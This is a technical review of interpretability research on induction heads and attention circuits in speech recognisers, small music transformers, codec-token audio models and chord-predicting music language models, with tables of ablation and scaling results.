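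Fedorchenko and Alumäe's random control is better than most, but they report only an average over ten sets of heads, not the spread between them. Das (2026) found a large spread in *Inherited Heads*, a study of how audio language models keep track of speakers. Five random sets of 29 heads, all matched by layer, redirected one model to a chosen speaker on anywhere from 0.8% to 65% of trials. For Gemma, the gap between the induction heads and the random average is probably too wide for this to matter, but for Ministral it would help to know whether any random set did as much damage as the induction heads.

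Fedorchenko and Alumäe also blocked heads one at a time and ranked them by how much the model's prediction loss rose. Of the 3% of heads that raised the loss most when blocked, 40% in Llama, 33% in Gemma and 40% in Ministral were also in the top 3% for prefix matching. Random heads from the same layers made up only 4–9%. Induction heads are heavily over-represented among the important heads, but most of the important heads are not among the strongest induction heads. The paper's claim that recognition is "concentrated in induction heads" is stronger than these percentages support.

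Some of the other heads may copy more loosely. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes two kinds of copying head in text models. Token induction heads copy exact tokens, while concept induction heads copy the meaning of whole words and help with translation. A test on random tokens is likely to miss concept heads, because random strings have no meaning to copy. A speech embedding is never identical to a text token, so concept heads are the obvious ones to test next.

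The heads' attention patterns also fit the account. Among the speech embeddings, the top induction heads attended most strongly to the word the model was about to write for 64–76% of tokens, compared with 45–56% for the heads that gave the most attention to speech overall. A head could produce the same pattern by following the recording at a steady pace without matching words, but the induction heads' high scores on random text make matching the more likely explanation.

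### Pairs of heads that cancel

The most important head in each recogniser has a partner in the same layer that partly counteracts it. Fedorchenko and Alumäe argue that the two together read the audio more sharply than the first head does alone.

Their argument starts from what a head writes. The output of head h at position t is

oₕ(t) = Σⱼ aₕ(t, j) · Wₕvⱼ,

where aₕ(t, j) is the attention from t to position j, vⱼ is the value vector at j, and Wₕ is the head's part of the output matrix. All three language models save memory by letting groups of heads share their keys and values, and both members of each pair belong to the same group. They read the same vⱼ and differ only in where they attend and in how they project the result. Their joint output from the speech embeddings is

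o₁(t) + o₂(t) = Σⱼ [ a₁(t, j)W₁ + a₂(t, j)W₂ ] vⱼ.

Now suppose that the partner projects every value in roughly the opposite direction, so that W₂vⱼ ≈ −λW₁vⱼ for some positive number λ. Then

o₁(t) + o₂(t) ≈ W₁ Σⱼ [ a₁(t, j) − λa₂(t, j) ] vⱼ.

The pair behaves like one head whose attention is a₁ − λa₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the attention weights of the first and second heads. For example, if the first head puts 0.5 on the right word and 0.5 on irrelevant audio, and the second puts 0.25 and 0.5 on the same two places, then with λ = 0.8 the pair puts 0.3 on the word and 0.1 on the irrelevant audio. The word's share rises from 50% to 75%.

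*Differential Transformer* (2024) proposed the same subtraction as a new design for attention, comparing it to an amplifier that cancels noise common to two inputs. In that design, both attention maps are built into the architecture and trained together. The pairs in Llama, Gemma and Ministral arose in ordinary text training, and nobody knows why. They have more to cancel in speech than in text, because each spoken word occupies several similar positions. *Compress the Cache, Not the Speech Embedding* (2026) describes a related problem in another speech model, where attention in a deep layer follows the right stretch of audio but spreads over near-duplicate positions.

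Fedorchenko and Alumäe found the same pair of heads in all three seeds of each recogniser. In the table, "main head" means the more important of the two, and each share is the fraction of attention to speech that falls on the word the model has just written.

| Language model | λ | Share, main head alone | Share, pair | WER, main head blocked | WER, both blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.78–0.82 | 52–57% | 64–67% | 45–56% | 3.8–7.2% |
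| Gemma 2-2B | 0.92–0.94 | 74–76% | 80–81% | 58–149% | 15–39% |
| Ministral 3-3B | 0.73–0.74 | 78–80% | 80–81% | 5.1–13.8% | 3.3–4.2% |

The blocking results are the best evidence that the two heads work as a unit. With the main head blocked, Llama gets about half the words wrong, but blocking the partner head as well restores most of the accuracy. Blocking the partner alone left WER unchanged in Gemma and Ministral. The partner normally subtracts from what the main head writes to the residual stream. When the main head can no longer read the audio, the partner still subtracts, which corrupts the stream. The two heads are in the same layer and compute in parallel, so the partner can't adjust. The copy-suppressing heads known from text models can sometimes adjust. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes two in GPT-2 Small whose attention changes when a researcher alters what earlier heads have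 written.

The claim about sharper attention is weaker. The two projections are only roughly opposite, with median cosines between −0.66 and −0.79, so about half of what the partner writes, by squared length, lies in directions that the formula ignores. The shares in the table also leave out all negative attention, which still affects the residual stream. Subtracting almost any broad attention pattern and discarding the negative part would tend to sharpen what remains, so the test needs a comparison that replaces the partner with another head. In Ministral, the gain is only a point or two.

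The pairs also differ from induction heads in that they attend to the audio of the word just written, not the audio of the next word. They could help the model track its position in the recording, which would resolve the ambiguity in "the cat chased the dog", but no experiment has tested this.

Cancellation also complicates the earlier results. A head can look vital when a researcher blocks it alone, mainly because its partner is still active, and the ranking of important heads relies on this kind of test. The same problem could affect the ten induction heads, since Fedorchenko and Alumäe do not say whether these include either member of a pair. If they included only one member of Gemma's pair, part of Gemma's large loss would come from the uncancelled partner rather than from missing induction. Listing the ten heads, or repeating the test without the pair, would show whether this happened.

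### Similar heads in other speech models

No other study has tested induction heads in a recogniser with a frozen language model, but several from 2025 and 2026 support parts of the account.

Das provides the closest evidence on whether a speech model inherits working attention heads from its text model. The task was to describe what one of six speakers in a recording talks about. Das ranked the heads of a text-only model on a written version of the task, then increased the attention of the top hundred heads to one speaker's segment in the corresponding audio model. In Ultravox, which is built on a frozen Llama model, this made the audio model describe the chosen speaker on 85% of trials, although the heads were chosen without using any audio. Using a hundred random heads instead gave 45%. When Das ranked the heads on audio, 71 of the top hundred were the same, compared with about 20 expected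 by chance. These heads find the passage a user asks about, which is not induction, but they too were trained on text and work on audio.

Moumen, Sun and Woodland (2026) reached a similar conclusion about whole layers in *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs*. They found that nearly the same layers of SLAM-ASR models were redundant whether they measured with text or with speech. After they removed 43.8% of Llama 3.1-8B's layers and did some retraining around the gap, its WER on clean speech rose only from 2.65% to 3.28%. Given this redundancy, it is not surprising that Llama and Ministral can transcribe without their ten best induction heads.

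Two other teams found heads that attend to the audio of the word the model is about to write, as an induction head should. Kim (2026), in *UMAI*, located each word in the recording by combining the attention of all 448 heads in the recogniser Qwen3-ASR, and the fitting procedure gave one head 91% of the weight. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AudioKV*, scored heads in several audio language models by how many of their most-attended positions fell within the right word, and only a few scored highly. They used the scores to decide which heads should keep the most stored audio when memory is short. With 40% of the usual memory, one model's accuracy on English speech fell only from 98.3% to 97.8%, compared with 60.6% under the best rival method. On Chinese speech, their method failed completely with the same amount of memory. The method also smooths the scores over time, so the choice of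 heads does not fully explain the English result.

It is unclear whether these heads are induction heads. Neither team ran the random-token test on them, though it would take little effort. Both teams used models already trained on speech, so the heads could have learned to follow audio directly.

*AHAMask* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggests that SALMONN's speech recognition draws on far more than a few specialised heads. The researchers trained an on/off switch for every attention head so that a model would perform a task without any instruction. For speech recognition, SALMONN kept 1,525 of its 1,600 heads and matched its usual WER of 2.1%. Qwen2-Audio-Instruct kept 653 of 1,024 and did slightly better than with an instruction. Keeping the same number of randomly chosen heads raised WER to 21% in SALMONN and to 165% in Qwen2-Audio-Instruct. The heads left on had to select the task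 as well as carry it out, so a head that stays on does not necessarily read the audio.

### Turning up the induction heads in noise

Noise makes SLAM-ASR models output words that were not spoken, because the language model tends to continue with plausible text when the audio is unclear. In *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that while a small recogniser was producing such words, almost all of its attention went to text, in every layer. Fedorchenko and Alumäe reasoned that strengthening the heads that attend to the audio might restore the balance between audio and text.

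The researchers multiplied the output of the top 3% of induction heads by 1.5 (20 heads in Llama, 6 in Gemma and 25 in Ministral). The test used 800 recordings with added white noise or babble (many people talking). The speech was either as loud as the noise (0 decibels) or 5 decibels louder. The figures are mean word error rates (WERs) over the three seeds.

| Language model | Babble at 0 dB, unchanged | Babble at 0 dB, induction heads × 1.5 | All noise, unchanged | All noise, induction heads × 1.5 | All noise, random heads × 1.5 |
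|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 89.0% | 81.8% | 41.9% | 39.9% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 148.6% | 150.0% | 66.9% | 67.4% | 70.0% |
| Ministral 3-3B | 86.0% | 81.8% | 39.6% | 38.5% | 39.9% |

Scaling improved Llama and Ministral, almost entirely in the loudest babble. In the other noisy conditions, their WER changed by less than a point. Gemma got slightly worse, even though it had depended most on its induction heads in the blocking test. On clean speech, scaling raised WER by at most 0.2 points.

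The error counts suggest that the scaled models inserted fewer words but did not recognise more of what the speaker said. In loud babble, Llama's inserted words fell from 40.4% to 32.1% of the words actually spoken, a drop of 8.3 points. Its WER fell by only 7.2 points, so wrong and missing words together rose by about a point. Ministral shows the same pattern. A much cruder measure, such as stopping the transcript when it grows too long for the recording, might also reduce insertions, but Fedorchenko and Alumäe did not test one.

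Their other comparison also makes induction heads look less special. They scaled the heads that had mattered most when blocked one at a time, whether or not these were induction heads. In Gemma, this gave an average WER in noise 4.5 points lower than scaling the induction heads did, and about 4 points lower than the unchanged model's. The two choices did equally well in Ministral, and the induction heads were clearly better only in Llama. So scaling can help Gemma, but a text-based score picks the wrong heads for it.

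Even where scaling helps, a WER of 82% is too high for a usable transcript. Other methods may work better. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (Kuang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the heads unchanged. Among the tokens the model rates nearly as likely as its first choice, it favours the one that best fits the audio. Without any training, this removed 39–57% of the failures detected in four recognisers. Kuang, Zheng and colleagues counted failures such as unwanted translation and endless repetition, and used different recordings, so their results are not directly comparable with those from scaling. Yan and colleagues instead trained extra layers that attend only to the audio, along with a module that helps align sound and text, and cut the rate of inserted words on clean speech from 3.69% to 0.74%.

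The simplest alternative is a recogniser without a language model. Kumar and colleagues compared SLAM-ASR with one that had the same type of speech encoder and a plain output layer. Both had a word error rate of 2.6% on audiobooks. On telephone conversations, without further training, the plain recogniser's error rate was 38.5% and SLAM-ASR's exceeded 100%. SLAM-ASR also lost accuracy much faster as babble grew louder. Kumar and colleagues recommend a conventional recogniser for very noisy recordings.

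The finding may be more useful in training, where Fedorchenko and Alumäe suggest updating only the strongest induction heads and the projector instead of the whole language model. Kumar and colleagues lowered WER on call-centre recordings from 13.8% to 11.6% by adding LoRA, so there is room for improvement. Nobody has yet tried training the induction heads alone.

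## Copying of repeated passages in small music transformers

The induction heads in SpiritLM and the SLAM-ASR recognisers were learned largely or wholly from text. In *How Far Back Should a Transformer Look?*, Fathi (2026) trained small transformers on music alone, so any copying they do was learned from music. On folk tunes, the models learned to find an earlier occurrence of the current passage and repeat what followed it. Induction heads produce the same behaviour in text, but Fathi did not examine any attention heads. Written folk tunes also suit exact copying much better than recorded sound does.

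### Melodies as tokens

Fathi reduced every piece to a single line of melody. The software divides each quarter note into four steps and records the highest pitch sounding at each step, so a bar in 4/4 time takes 16 tokens. The basic vocabulary has 48 tokens, one for rests and 47 for pitches. A quarter note and four sixteenth notes at the same pitch both become one token repeated four times, because no token marks where a note begins.

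The models learned from four collections, one at a time. Nottingham contains about a thousand folk tunes, and O'Neill's contains Irish tunes published in 1903. MusicNet contains scores of classical pieces, and MAESTRO contains recorded piano performances, which Fathi sampled every 125 milliseconds. In both folk collections, the software wrote out each section marked with a repeat sign twice, note for note. By contrast, a pianist rarely plays a passage twice with the same timing at every 125-millisecond step.

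Fathi trained separate models to predict the next token from the previous 6, 18, 48, 96, 192 or 336 tokens, and tested them all on the same notes. In 4/4 time, these lengths range from under half a bar to 21 bars. Each model's score is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct token. Lower is better, and a probability of one half scores one bit.

### A short first layer and a long second layer

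Each model has two layers of four heads and about 2.5 million parameters. Fathi limited how far back each layer can attend. If the first layer sees b₁ positions and the second sees b₂, counting the current one, the model as a whole sees

T = b₁ + b₂ − 1

tokens. In the 336-token models, the first layer sees 18 positions and the second sees 319.

This division suits the induction circuit because its first step needs only nearby tokens, while its second has to reach the matching place directly, however far back it is. If the two layers shared the context equally, the second could reach back only about 168 tokens. Information from further back could still arrive through the first layer, but that layer would have gathered it without information about which passage is relevant to the current note. An earlier version of Fathi's models had this problem, predicting repeats up to 168 tokens back well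 but improving much less on more distant ones.

The first layer's wide view probably also matters. In the Nottingham training tunes, 69% of tokens are the same as the token before them, so a head that matched only the current token would mostly predict that the note continues. The head has to match a longer stretch of melody to find the right place. Induction heads in text models also do this to some extent. In a replication included in Olsson and colleagues' paper, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replaced an induction head's attention with simple rules. A rule that matched one token recovered about 65% of the head's effect on the model's loss, and adding matches of two tokens recovered another 10%.

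### Where longer context helps

The table gives the average score in bits per token over three training runs.

| Context (tokens) | Nottingham | O'Neill's | MusicNet | MAESTRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.391 | 1.692 | 2.512 | 3.283 |
| 18 | 1.440 | 1.543 | 2.366 | 3.177 |
| 48 | 1.529 | 1.449 | 2.159 | 3.097 |
| 96 | 1.274 | 1.160 | 2.080 | 3.040 |
| 192 | 0.567 | 0.791 | 2.050 | 3.013 |
| 336 | 0.405 | 0.497 | 2.067 | 2.987 |
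| Notes with an earlier match in view at 336 | 71.0% | 73.3% | 10.5% | 0.8% |

The loss fell by 71% on Nottingham but by only 9% on MAESTRO. The drop on Nottingham raised the typical probability of the correct token from about 38% to 76%.

The last row counts a note as having an earlier match if the 16 tokens before it also occurred earlier in the piece. Fathi measured the distance to the nearest match as

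ℓ(t) = min { t − j : the 16 tokens before j equal the 16 tokens before t }.

A model with context length T can see the whole match if ℓ(t) + 16 ≤ T. In the Nottingham dataset, the token that followed the earlier passage was also the correct next token for 97% of the notes with a match.

Predictions improved when the context included the match. With 192 tokens of context, the Nottingham models scored 0.20 bits on notes whose match was 81 to 176 tokens back and 0.96 bits on notes whose match was 177 to 320 tokens back, about the same as the 0.93 for notes with no match. Extending the context to 336 tokens to include the more distant matches lowered the score on those notes from 0.96 to 0.18. Notes with a match accounted for 87% of the total improvement on Nottingham. On MAESTRO, the improvement was much smaller and 98% of it came from notes without a match. Fathi did not identify what the models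 were using there.

### Editing the earlier passage

Notes in repeated sections might simply be easier to predict, so Fathi also edited the context of trained models. The first edit replaced every earlier occurrence of the 16-token passage, and the token after it, with notes from another tune. This raised the 336-token Nottingham models' loss on notes in repeated sections from 0.19 to 1.06 bits, while overwriting equally long stretches elsewhere in the context left it at 0.19. The second edit changed only the token after each earlier occurrence, and raised the probability of the swapped-in pitch from 0.3% to 62%. On O'Neill's, the first edit raised the loss from 0.22 to 1.24 bits, and the second raised the probability of the swapped-in pitch from 0.4% to 71%.

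These edits are strong causal evidence that the models copy from the earlier passage, but they do not show how the models find it. Folk tunes often have sections of eight bars, or 128 tokens in 4/4 time, so a head that attends a fixed distance back could copy many repeats, and both edits would disrupt it. Such heads may help, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the models predict repeats well at many different distances. One test would be to overwrite the earlier 16 tokens but leave the token after them in place. A head that relies on distance alone would still copy that token correctly.

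Some heads in music transformers seem to attend by distance. In *Multitrack Music Transformer*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a six-layer model on orchestral scores and examined the eight heads in its last layer. They measured how much attention each head gave to notes k beats earlier, then subtracted the share those notes would get if the head attended to everything equally. Several heads gave extra attention to notes 4, 8, 12 or 16 beats back, which in 4/4 time is the same place in an earlier bar. The model also attended most to notes at the same position within the beat. Dong and colleagues did not remove any heads or check whether the attended notes followed a matching passage, so their analysis does not distinguish induction heads from heads that attend a fixed number of beats back.

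### Comparison with a simple lookup rule

Fathi also tested how well explicit copying would work without a trained long-context model. The lookup rule searches the same 336 tokens for the nearest place where the last 32 tokens occurred before. If there is none, it tries the last 16 tokens, then the last 8. When it finds a match of length h, followed by token c, it gives each token v the probability

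p(v) = λₕ · 1[v = c] + (1 − λₕ) · p₆(v),

where 1[v = c] is 1 for the copied token and 0 for all others, and p₆ is the prediction of the 6-token model. On Nottingham, the fitted weights λₕ were 0.965, 0.869 and 0.625 for the three lengths, so the rule trusts longer matches more.

The rule scored 0.469 bits on Nottingham, recovering 94% of the improvement gained by going from 6 to 336 tokens of context. It recovered 97% on O'Neill's but only 11% on MAESTRO. The copying that the transformer learned therefore predicts folk tunes only slightly better than a short-context model with a search function does.

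On MusicNet, the transformer copied less than it could have. The rule found a match for 18% of the notes and scored 0.88 bits on them, while the 336-token transformer scored 1.60. One likely reason is that MusicNet has fewer exact repeats than Nottingham, and it also provided fewer than half as many training passages. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that induction heads form in text models only if pairs of tokens repeat often enough and the second token reliably follows the first. Music with few exact repeats may not repeat pairs often enough for induction heads to form, even when copying would sometimes help.

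The Nottingham models also copy passages when they generate music. Fathi gave them the first 336 tokens of a tune and had them generate 480 more. In real tunes, about half of all positions follow a 16-token passage that occurred earlier. In the generated music, the share was 41% for models with 192 or 336 tokens of context and 1% or less for models with up to 48. But these model figures depend on a sampling temperature chosen to make the output resemble real tunes, which usually meant favouring likely notes. When Fathi sampled from the models' unaltered probabilities, the share was below 10% even with long context.

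### Transposed repeats

Composers often repeat a phrase at a higher or lower pitch. Listeners can recognise it as the same phrase, but none of the pitch tokens match. To copy it, a model would have to compare the intervals between notes and then shift the next note by the right amount.

Fathi found no sign that the models copy passages in transposed form. For 0.9% of the Nottingham test notes, the preceding 16 tokens had occurred earlier only in transposed form. Shifting the note that followed the earlier passage by the same interval would have predicted the next note correctly 79% of the time. But the 336-token models had a loss of 1.08 bits on these notes, no better than their 0.93 bits on other notes without an exact match.

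This is weak evidence about what transformers can learn, because 0.9% is only about 300 notes and learning the skill would have improved the models' predictions very little. Fathi transposed the training tunes at random but shifted each passage as a whole, so repeats within it stayed at the same pitch as each other. This transposition seems to have helped ordinary copying. Without it, the models overfitted the training tunes within 24 passes through the data, and only one of three 336-token models learned to copy well. Music with many transposed phrases, or tokens that represent intervals instead of pitches, would be a better test.

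### How copying appears during training

With 96 tokens of context, whether a model learned to copy depended partly on its random starting weights. Fathi trained ten such models on Nottingham for 200 epochs, or passes through the data. Six plateaued and then improved abruptly between epochs 41 and 172. Five of those six finished between 0.89 and 0.99 bits, while the four that did not make this jump finished between 1.34 and 1.40. With 192 tokens of context, all ten models made the jump between epochs 34 and 60. Fathi's usual rule, which stops training after 20 epochs without improvement, would have stopped two of the six successful 96-token runs before they learned to copy. Researchers who train a music model only briefly, or only once, could therefore wrongly conclude that it does not learn to copy.

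Induction heads in text models also form abruptly. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on artificial character sequences. The models first learned which characters usually follow each other and later developed an induction head. Two-layer models predicted the characters that depended on context with at least 95% accuracy, compared with about 55% for one-layer models.

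Longer context made copying easier to learn in Fathi's experiments, whereas Muşat and colleagues proved that it slows the formation of the circuit. Their synthetic inputs each contain one useful match, so extra context adds only irrelevant tokens. In folk tunes, extra context also adds repeats. The share of Nottingham notes with a match in the context rises from 16.5% at 96 tokens to 53% at 192. Aoyama and colleagues found that text models with longer contexts needed fewer training updates to form induction heads, and that models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer formed none. They suspect that the heads form earlier because each update covers more tokens. That cannot explain Fathi's result, because Fathi's models predicted the same notes at every context length.

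### Whether induction heads do the copying

Fathi calls the connection to induction heads "an analogy rather than an identification". The models copy what followed an earlier match, and they learn to do so abruptly. Both observations fit induction heads, but the same behaviour can have different causes. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) describes text models in which partly different sets of heads sustain repetition, depending on the kind of prompt.

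An earlier model of Fathi's had only one attention layer and gained nothing from long context, as one would expect if copying requires two layers. However, it also averaged its results over all positions, which alone could have prevented copying. A one-layer model without the averaging would be a fairer comparison.

Each model has only eight heads, so they would be easy to examine. Researchers could score them on random melodies that repeat after varying distances, then remove the highest-scoring heads and see whether the loss on repeated passages rises. They could also replace a head's attention with an exact matching rule, as Redwood Research did.

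Even if the heads turned out to be induction heads, the results on folk tunes would overstate how much copying helps with other music, because much of the repetition comes from written-out repeat signs. The test also left out tunes too short to fill a 384-token window, which were less repetitive and included more than half of those from O'Neill's.

### Repeats in recorded sound

One of Fathi's experiments tested what happens when the same notes receive different codes. An autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, converted each group of six tokens into a code of 64 binary values. A second set of transformers learned to predict these codes. A repeated passage gets the same codes only if it starts at the same point within a group of six, and 34% of the Nottingham repeats did.

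With 336 tokens of context, these models scored 0.20 bits per binary value when the repeat was aligned with the groups, 0.34 when it was not, and 0.77 when there was no repeat. Much of the benefit of copying therefore remained even when the codes differed. This is encouraging for audio, but the codes were unusually easy to work with. They contained little besides the notes, and the autoencoder could reconstruct 99.9% of the original tokens from them. Codec tokens also have to represent timbre, loudness and many other details of the sound.

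Music recordings have a similar alignment problem. MusicGen, introduced in *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (2023), uses the EnCodec codec, which divides each second of sound into 50 steps. At 120 beats per minute, a four-beat bar lasts exactly 100 steps. At 128 beats per minute, it lasts 93.75 steps, so an exactly repeated one-bar loop starts at a different point within a step in each of four consecutive bars.

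Even much smaller shifts can change codec tokens. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AudioCodecBench*, shifted recordings by 2 milliseconds and found that codecs built for accurate reconstruction, including EnCodec, kept fewer tokens unchanged than codecs that also represent content. O'Reilly, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), in *Code Drift*, ran a similar test on speech. The codecs whose tokens changed most under small shifts tended to preserve sound quality best through 25 rounds of encoding and decoding. Accurate reconstruction and repeatable tokens may therefore partly conflict.

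Alignment also matters when the tokens represent only melody. *Pitch Contour Tokenization using VQ-VAE* (2026) describes a tokeniser for the pitch curves of pansori, a Korean form of sung storytelling. Shifting the point where the first segment of a curve began left only 46% to 56% of the tokens unchanged, depending on the tokeniser version and the size of the shift.

Tokens also depend on the surrounding sound. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Inconsistency in Discrete Audio Tokens*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) encoded short pieces of speech once on their own and once as part of the full recording. With eight codebooks, EnCodec gave the same token both times in 40% of cases, or 61% for the first three codebooks, which store the most information. A codec they trained to be more consistent reached 71% with eight codebooks. These figures probably exaggerate the problem for long musical repeats,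 because the test pieces lasted 0.2 seconds and every token was near an edge, whereas most of a repeated verse has the same surroundings both times.

*Analysing the Language of Neural Audio Codecs* (Park, Takamichi and colleagues, 2025) found that sequences of two or three codec tokens recur often in speech, while those of four or more are nearly unique. If music behaves the same way, long exact matches may be rare for this reason too, and an induction head would find many short matches that do little to predict what comes next. The sound also changes when musicians play a passage again instead of looping it. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) points out that codec tokens encode the rendered sound, so a match requires almost identical audio.

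Copying could be easier in models that first predict semantic tokens, which represent the content of the sound with less acoustic detail. In *MusicLM* (2023), a later stage adds the detail, and the finished sound can vary even when the semantic tokens are identical. Heads in the first stage could therefore match passages that sound slightly different. *YuE* (2025), which presents a model for generating whole songs, reports that a language model with 0.5 billion parameters failed to learn from purely acoustic tokens but did learn from tokens that combined semantic and acoustic information. The paper attributes this to the combined tokens being more stable. Noise can still change semantic tokens, at least in speech, as *StableToken* (2025) describes.

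A generator that continues its own music also avoids the problem, because it reads the tokens it generated instead of encoding the sound again. It could copy a chorus exactly, but learning to copy is difficult because repeats in the training recordings rarely match token for token.

### Attention heads in codec-token music models

A literature search in December 2026 found no measurement of prefix matching in a music model that predicts codec tokens. Pouw et al. and Fedorchenko & Alumäe measured it only on speech units and text. *SMITIN* (2024) probes individual heads in MusicGen, but to find heads that reflect musical traits, not heads that match or copy. *Music Circuit* (2026) describes the search for circuits in music generators as "largely unexplored".

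Two tests on MusicGen would help to separate the effects of the model from those of the codec. The first would repeat a random sequence of codec tokens exactly and compute each head's prefix-matching score. The second would encode a recorded loop whose repeats start at different points within a codec step, and measure how much attention the same heads give to the sound that followed the earlier occurrence. High scores on the first test and low attention on the second would suggest that the model has learned to match repeated tokens, but that the codec encodes the loop's repeats too inconsistently for the model to match them.

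## A search for circuits behind chord progressions

Fathi's experiments showed that small music transformers copy repeated passages, but not which parts of the models do the copying. In *Harmonic Circuit*, Yu and Xia (2026) searched two larger models of written music for the connections behind a different skill, choosing the chord that closes a phrase. When they cut fewer than 6% of the connections, both models usually got the chord wrong, while cutting the same number of random connections changed little. The method therefore finds connections the models need to predict the chord. But the most important ones lie inside written chord names, and a language model may need similar connections to read any text.

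### The task and the two models

Each musical key has a home chord, the tonic, where phrases tend to end. The chord built on the fifth note of the scale, the dominant, creates a tension that listeners expect the tonic to resolve. Musicians number chords by their place in the scale, so the tonic is I and the dominant is V. In A major, I is the A major chord and V is the E major chord.

ABC notation writes music as plain text. Letters stand for notes, numbers for their lengths, and a chord name in quotation marks comes before the notes it accompanies. A short passage in A major might read:

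`"A" A2 c2 e2 c2 | "E7" d2 B2 G2 B2 | "`

The text stops just before the next chord name. E7 is the dominant with an extra note, so the expected next letter is A, the root of the closing tonic chord. Yu and Xia tested whether the models predict this letter.

The task resembles indirect object identification, a standard test case for circuit research in language models. In both tasks, the model must predict one token that the context determines. For example, it should continue "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers explained this behaviour in the small language model GPT-2 with 26 attention heads, divided into seven groups with different roles.

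A model could find the closing chord by copying the tonic from the start of the passage, working out the key from the notes, or learning that A usually follows E7. An exact induction match would seldom help, because the passages begin at the last tonic chord before the dominant and so rarely contain an earlier move from dominant to tonic. For the same reason, the copying of long repeats that Fathi found in folk tunes probably matters little here.

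Most of the test passages come from Nottingham, the folk-tune collection that Fathi also used. Of its 1,034 tunes, 54 had no suitable passage and 17 duplicated others, which left 963. Yu and Xia also tested one of the models on 98 four-part chorales by Bach. They converted experts' harmonic analyses of these chorales into chord names. The input included all four voices up to the dominant, but no notes of the closing chord.

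The two models learned music in different ways. *ChatMusician* (2024) introduced a language model that reads and writes ABC notation as well as ordinary text. Its developers continued training Llama 2 on about two parts scores to one part writing about music, according to *A Survey of Foundation Models for Music Understanding* (2024). Yu and Xia used the 7-billion-parameter version. In *MuPT* (2024), Qu, Bai and colleagues trained a family of transformers from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of ABC notation. Yu and Xia used the smallest, which has 190 million parameters and 12 layers. MuPT must have learned any mechanism for harmony from scores, whereas ChatMusician could have adapted one from Llama 2.

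### Tracing a prediction backward

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for each connection, which is slow when there are many. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, proposed estimating all of them from a single run. Since the vector at each position is a sum, y = z₁ + … + zₘ, they score each part by how close it is to the total:

proximity(zⱼ, y) = max( ‖y‖₁ − ‖zⱼ − y‖₁, 0 ),

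where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing by the sum of all the proximities gives each part's share. Starting from the prediction, they then work backward through the layers and keep every connection whose share exceeds a threshold. On the indirect-object task, this took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search based on patching.

Yu and Xia used a related algorithm called Auto-Emergence, from *Information Flow Reveals When to Trust Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). That paper used it to judge whether a model's answer rests on the relevant parts of a retrieved document, not to find circuits.

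1. For each layer ℓ, a table C(ℓ) records how much each position j contributes to each later position i. Each entry is one connection, or edge.
2. The search starts at the position where the model makes its prediction. Every edge that enters this position, in any layer, becomes a candidate.
3. The algorithm adds the strongest candidate to the circuit. If that edge carries information from position j in layer k, the edges that enter j in layers below k become candidates too.
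4. It repeats step 3 until every token in the input has joined.

The last step makes the circuit larger than necessary because it requires the circuit to include even tokens unrelated to the closing chord, each through at least one edge. An edge also combines all the heads in a layer, so the result shows which positions exchange information but not which heads carry it.

Yu and Xia then cut all the edges in the circuit and measured the model's prediction again. For comparison, they cut five random sets with the same number of edges and averaged the results.

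### The effect of cutting the circuit

The main measure is the root-letter margin, the logit of the correct letter minus the highest logit among the other letters from A to G. The *net margin drop* is how much lower this margin is after cutting the circuit than after cutting random edges. The table gives the results on Nottingham.

| Model | Edges in the circuit | Net margin drop | Passages where the circuit mattered more than random edges | Correct predictions that became wrong |
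|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatMusician-7B | 1.7% | 2.52 | 95.6% | 83.2% |
| MuPT-190M | 5.3% | 1.07 | 75.4% | 88.3% |

Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so a drop of 2.52 makes the correct letter about 12 times less likely relative to the most likely alternative. MuPT's drop of 1.07 corresponds to a factor of about 3. In a quarter of the passages, cutting MuPT's circuit did no more harm than cutting random edges.

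After the cut, the correct tonic ranked behind several other tokens, while random cuts left accuracy almost unchanged. A model that could no longer write chord names would also score badly, so Yu and Xia ran a second test that compared only chord roots. They tried each possible root in the chord name, leaving the rest unchanged, and added up the log-probabilities the model gave to the name's tokens. They also merged different spellings of the same pitch, such as C♯ and D♭, leaving twelve roots. Accuracy still fell sharply, so the cut damaged the models' choice between chords.

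The circuit mattered more in minor keys, where the net margin drop was 3.49 for ChatMusician and 1.97 for MuPT, compared with 2.43 and 0.99 in major keys. Only 81 of the 963 passages were in minor keys, but the confidence intervals for major and minor do not overlap in either model. MuPT was much less accurate on the Bach chorales even before any cuts. As before, cutting its circuit lowered accuracy well below the level with random cuts.

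### Connections inside chord names

To find out which edges matter most, Yu and Xia grouped them by whether they start or end in a chord name. They cut the same number from each group, an average of 48 edges in ChatMusician and 43 in MuPT.

| Edges | Share of circuit, ChatMusician | Net margin drop, ChatMusician | Share of circuit, MuPT | Net margin drop, MuPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within one chord name | 10.7% | 1.36 | 4.5% | 0.44 |
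| Between two chord names | 6.7% | 0.56 | 2.8% | 0.11 |
| From a chord name to other text | 8.2% | 0.57 | 5.0% | 0.05 |
| From other text to a chord name | 16.3% | 0.09 | 19.8% | −0.13 |
| Outside chord names | 58.0% | −0.05 | 67.8% | 0.02 |

In ChatMusician, cutting 48 edges inside chord names, less than 7% of the circuit, had over half the effect of cutting the whole circuit. In MuPT, cutting the edges inside chord names, less than 3% of the circuit, had about two fifths of the effect. Most edges in both circuits were outside chord names, and cutting them had little effect. This would be expected if the algorithm included them only because it had to connect every token to the circuit.

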